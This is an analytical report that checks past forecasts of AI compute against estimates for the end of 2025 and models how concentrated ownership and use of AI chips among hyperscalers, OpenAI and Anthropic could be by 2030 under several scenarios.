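*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a detailed company-by-company forecast, accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Dean first estimated how many chips the world's factories could make. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, so the stock of compute would grow about 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Dean then divided the chips among owners, based mainly on each company's announced spending plans.

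Dean expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to own 18% each of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and Meta and xAI 9% each. Their combined 72% would be almost the same as the five-firm share of 71% that Epoch AI measured for the end of 2025. Dean expected concentration to increase mostly in the use of compute. OpenAI would go from using 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and Anthropic from 4% to 11%.

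Dean also forecast how much compute five of the companies would add in 2025, which allows a check. The first column below adds those gains to Dean's estimates for the end of 2024. The second gives Epoch AI's estimates, some of them as Network World reported them:

| Owner | Dean's forecast for end of 2025 (million H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (million H100e) | Share at end of 2025 | Dean's share for end of 2027 |
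|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | 5.0 | 25% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 3.6 | 2.5 | 13% | 18% |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 | 11% | 9% |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | 1.5 | 0.55 | 3% | 9% |
| World | 18 | 20 | | |

Dean's forecast of the world total was close, though the figure of 40 million for the end of 2026 now looks low, since the stock should be a little over 50 million by then. The forecast for Microsoft was almost exactly right. Google added more compute than any of its rivals, whereas Dean had expected it to expand more slowly than they did because it already had so much.

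The forecast was least accurate for xAI, which ended the year with about a third of the compute predicted. Dean relied on an announcement that xAI would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. The combined forecast for the five companies was also too high. Their forecast gains add up to 9.7 million H100e, slightly more than the growth Dean expected in the whole world's stock.

SpaceX could still reach a 9% share by the end of 2027. If the world had 100 million H100e by then, SpaceX would need to add six or seven million in 2027. That would take about 2.5 gigawatts at the ratio of compute to power planned for Oracle's New Mexico campus. SpaceX has 3.6 gigawatts under construction.

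Dean's forecast for AI developers has been more accurate. Dean predicted that the leading developer would use 9% of the world's compute from mid-2025 to early 2026, and OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 was 9% of all compute sold. Dean also predicted that a leading developer would begin building its own data centers in late 2026, after its annualized revenue reached $50 billion. Anthropic's first dedicated data centers opened in 2026, with chips it leases directly.

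The combined 31% share that Dean forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027 is harder to reach. They should have close to 12 million H100e at the end of 2026, so to reach 31% they would have to use about 40% of all the compute added in 2027. OpenAI has plans on that scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

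### Forecasts for data centers and regions

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* found that hyperscale operators had 48% of the world's data center capacity at the end of 2025 and expects them to have 67% by 2031. Synergy tracks the sites of large cloud and internet companies, more than 320 companies that rent out data center space, and hardware sales to businesses that run their own data centers. The forecast dates from April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026).

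It is too early to judge the accuracy of this forecast, but Synergy has already raised it once. In mid-2025, Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* put the share at 61% in 2030. If the share rises steadily from 48% in 2025 to 67% in 2031, as Synergy now forecasts, it will reach about 64% in 2030, three points higher than the earlier forecast.

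Neither version is much evidence about the five-firm share of AI compute. Synergy uses "hyperscale" for a much larger group, which had 21 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Apple, in the count described in TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. The figures also cover ordinary servers. In Synergy's forecast, hyperscalers gain share mainly because their capacity more than triples by 2031, while capacity at businesses that run their own data centers grows much more slowly. Those businesses had 56% of the world's capacity in 2018 and 32% at the end of 2025, and Synergy expects them to have 19% in 2031. They never owned most of the world's AI chips, so the hyperscalers can't gain a similar share of AI compute from them.

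Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) projects that by 2031 just under 70% of AI compute will be in the United States, 15% in China, 5% in Europe and 11% elsewhere. It combines a count of announced projects with an estimate of how many chips could be made with the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on leading-edge chips.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, so its 15% for China would be a smaller share in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. By its figures, China now has 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. If that ratio stayed the same, 15% in gigawatts would be about 6.5% in H100e.

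Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious European policy that would raise Europe's share to 15%, mostly at the expense of the United States. Part of the plan is to attract investment from American AI companies, which would still own the chips they installed in Europe. A large shift between regions could therefore barely change the five-firm share.

### Projects under construction

Epoch AI's directory of large data centers gives an owner and a construction schedule for each site, so adding up the sites by owner might seem a good way to forecast ownership. The totals in Globaia (2026), a copy of the directory from early September, show what the 86 sites listed then should have:

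| Date | Compute (million H100e) | IT power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| January 2027 | 24.6 | 19.1 |
| January 2028 | 51.9 | 31.4 |
| January 2029 | 64.0 | 35.6 |
| January 2030 | 64.0 | 35.7 |

The total barely changes after January 2029 because, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, researchers can't yet verify sites that companies will start later. This is not a forecast that construction will stop. Only three of the 86 sites are in China.

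The schedule also overrepresents owners with well-publicized projects. Oracle's five Stargate sites, with about 15 million H100e, would equal nearly a quarter of the directory's total for January 2029, although Oracle owned only about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Oracle's share will probably rise, but by much less than that. Neoclouds are more common among the small sites, owning six of the 22 smallest and about a fifth of the compute planned at those 22.

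The schedule looks optimistic even for the next few months. The 86 sites would have to add 10.7 million H100e between September and January, three times what they added in the previous four months. Only two of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026 had done so by late November, so the January figure is probably too high.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a median forecast of 0.21 gigawatts for the 2028 capacity of Discovery Loop, an AI lab that several prominent Google researchers founded in August 2026. At the New Mexico campus's ratio of compute to power, that is about 600,000 H100e. Even with famous founders and access to capital, the start-up would therefore have well under 1% of the world's compute, whether it owned or rented the chips.

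### The years that decide the 2030 share

None of these forecasts gives a five-firm share for 2030, but the arithmetic that links stock and additions can produce one. The result depends on how much of the 2030 stock dates from each year. This table compares three growth paths, with no retirement of old chips:

| Year of sale | Stock grows 2.5 times a year | Additions grow 1.5 times a year after 2026 | Additions stay at 33 million H100e |
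|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or earlier | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 2026 | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 2027 | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 2028 | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| 2029 | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 2030 | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| **Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e)** | **1,950** | **455** | **185** |

On the fastest path, chips sold in 2029 and 2030 make up 84% of the 2030 stock, so an owner's share of that stock would be almost the same as its share of the chips sold in those two years. On the slowest path, those chips make up only 36% of the stock.

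The fastest path is hard to pay for. If chips keep delivering 37% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $11 trillion in 2030, or about 9% of the world's present economic output. The middle path needs spending to grow by only 10% a year. That is probably too low for 2027, when analysts expect a much bigger increase, but growth could slow later. Europe 2031 forecasts a slowdown, with growth in AI power capacity falling from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

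Retiring old chips would give recent purchases even more weight. Suppose every chip lasted only four years, the short end of the lifespans companies use in their accounts. Chips from 2029 and 2030 would then make up 86% of the stock on the fastest path, 69% on the middle path and 50% on the slowest. A shortage of chips would encourage owners to keep old ones longer, while a shortage of electricity would encourage them to replace old chips sooner.

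A group's share in 2030 is its share of each year's chips multiplied by that year's percentage in the table, summed over all years. On the middle path, buying ten percentage points more of the chips sold in 2030 raises a group's final share by 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 points for the same increase in 2026.

### Four cases

The cases below use the middle path. Some of their inputs come from data, though even these are estimates, and the rest are assumptions:

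| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | Measured from chip sales |
| Hyperscalers' share of it | 71% | Measured |
| Compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 2.9 million H100e | Measured |
| Additions in 2026 | 33 million H100e | Extrapolated |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of 2026 additions | 27% | Outside forecasts |
| Growth of additions after 2026 | 1.5 times a year | Assumed |
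| Hyperscalers' usual share of additions | 70% | Assumed, from 72% in 2024–25 and about 68% in early 2026 |
| Split among the five hyperscalers | As at the end of 2025 | Assumed |
| Chip retirement | None | Assumed |

If present shares persist, the hyperscalers will buy 70% of the chips every year, and OpenAI and Anthropic will use 27% of new compute, almost all of it rented.

In the case where developers buy their own chips, OpenAI and Anthropic together acquire 5% of new compute in 2026 and 2027 and 15% from 2028. Four-fifths of the compute they acquire would otherwise have gone to hyperscalers. The two developers also use 40% of new compute from 2027. The chips they acquire from 2028 would need about 18 gigawatts if they were as efficient as the ones planned for New Mexico. That is close to the 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners hope to finance.

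In the credit squeeze scenario, the hyperscalers buy as many chips as planned in 2028 and 2029, while everyone else buys half as many. OpenAI and Anthropic can use only 15% of new compute in those years.

In the case where sovereign and Chinese building accelerates, Huawei's output rises to 15 million H100e in 2030, and the Gulf, European, Indian and South Korean programs complete everything they have announced. Chinese companies would own about 32 million H100e and the other programs 24 million. The extra Chinese chips add to the world's total, while the other programs take chips that would have gone to other buyers, 70% of them to hyperscalers.

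| Case | Today's five hyperscalers | Five largest owners in 2030 | Use by OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, for comparison | 71% | 71% | 15% |
| Present shares persist | 70% | 70% | 26% |
| Developers buy their own chips | 60% | 62% | 38% |
| Credit tightens in 2028 | 75% | 75% | 22% |
| Sovereign and Chinese building accelerates | 63% | 63% | 25% |

When developers buy their own chips, the five-firm share of ownership falls by nine points, while the two developers' share of use more than doubles. A government worried about who can train the most capable models would probably care more about the second change.

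The effect of a credit squeeze depends heavily on its timing. If it began in 2027 and lasted two years, the hyperscalers would own 73% of the 2030 stock, because many of those chips would be bought during the recovery. If it began in 2028 and continued through 2030, they would own 79%. Both figures assume that the hyperscalers can keep buying. If they, rather than other buyers, halved their purchases in 2028 and 2029, their share would fall to 65%.

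Slower growth makes the biggest difference to the sovereign and Chinese case, because the amounts in that case are fixed. The hyperscalers' share would fall to 55% if everyone else's additions stayed at 33 million H100e a year, and would be 68% if the stock grew 2.5-fold each year. In the other cases, the growth path changes the hyperscalers' share by only about two points, and a four-year chip life changes it by about one point on the middle path.

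SpaceX could also change the ranking without changing concentration. If SpaceX bought 10% of new compute from 2027 and present shares otherwise persisted, the combined share of today's five hyperscalers would fall to 66%. SpaceX would replace Oracle in the top five with a 9% share, and the top five owners would still hold 70%.

Some of these cases could happen together, and some would make others less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money to acquire chips, so a credit squeeze would probably stop them from buying 15% of the world's new compute. Gulf governments have their own money and might replace private lenders.

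### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The hyperscalers' share of each year's new compute will distinguish most of these cases sooner than their share of the total stock. In 2028, they would buy 70% of new chips if present shares persisted, 58% if developers bought their own, and 82% in a credit squeeze. At the end of that year, they would own 70%, 63% and 75% of the total stock in the same three cases, and errors in the ownership estimates could hide differences of that size.

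| Observation | Latest figure | What would favor another case |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data center revenue | 53% in the quarter that ended in January 2026 | A rise well above 60% would suggest that credit is holding back smaller buyers |
| Share of new TPUs that developers buy or lease directly | 10–20% expected for 2026 | About 40% by 2028 would suggest that developers are becoming large owners |
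| CoreWeave's growth compared with the world's | About equal | Much slower growth would point to a credit squeeze |
| Huawei's yearly output | 0.88 million H100e | Several million by 2028 would put China ahead of even the fast case |
| Chips the United States lets the Emirates buy | 100,000 a year, reportedly | Several hundred thousand a year would favor the sovereign case |

Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google. It plans to revisit this rule, according to its *Methodology* (2026), but until it does, its figures for 2026 and later will overstate the hyperscalers' share. TPUs are about a quarter of new compute, so developers that acquired 40% of them would get 10% of new compute. OpenAI would have to buy other chips to bring the developers' share to 15%. An early sign of whether it will do so is who it chooses to own the chips in southern Ohio, where the first 800 megawatts should start in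 2028.

Chip rental prices can help explain a slowdown at neoclouds. If CoreWeave lost share while rental prices stayed high, the likely cause would be a shortage of credit or chips. If rental prices fell and hyperscalers cut capital expenditure, weak demand would be the better explanation, and the five-firm share could fall.

The sovereign and Chinese case would barely affect ownership figures before 2029, because Huawei's output grows late and construction has not begun on most of the Gulf capacity. In 2027, satellite images of foundations and cooling equipment at the later Emirati sites would be better evidence than those figures. Researchers should also look outside the Gulf, since Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, already has about 72,000 H100e at Lake Mariner in New York State.
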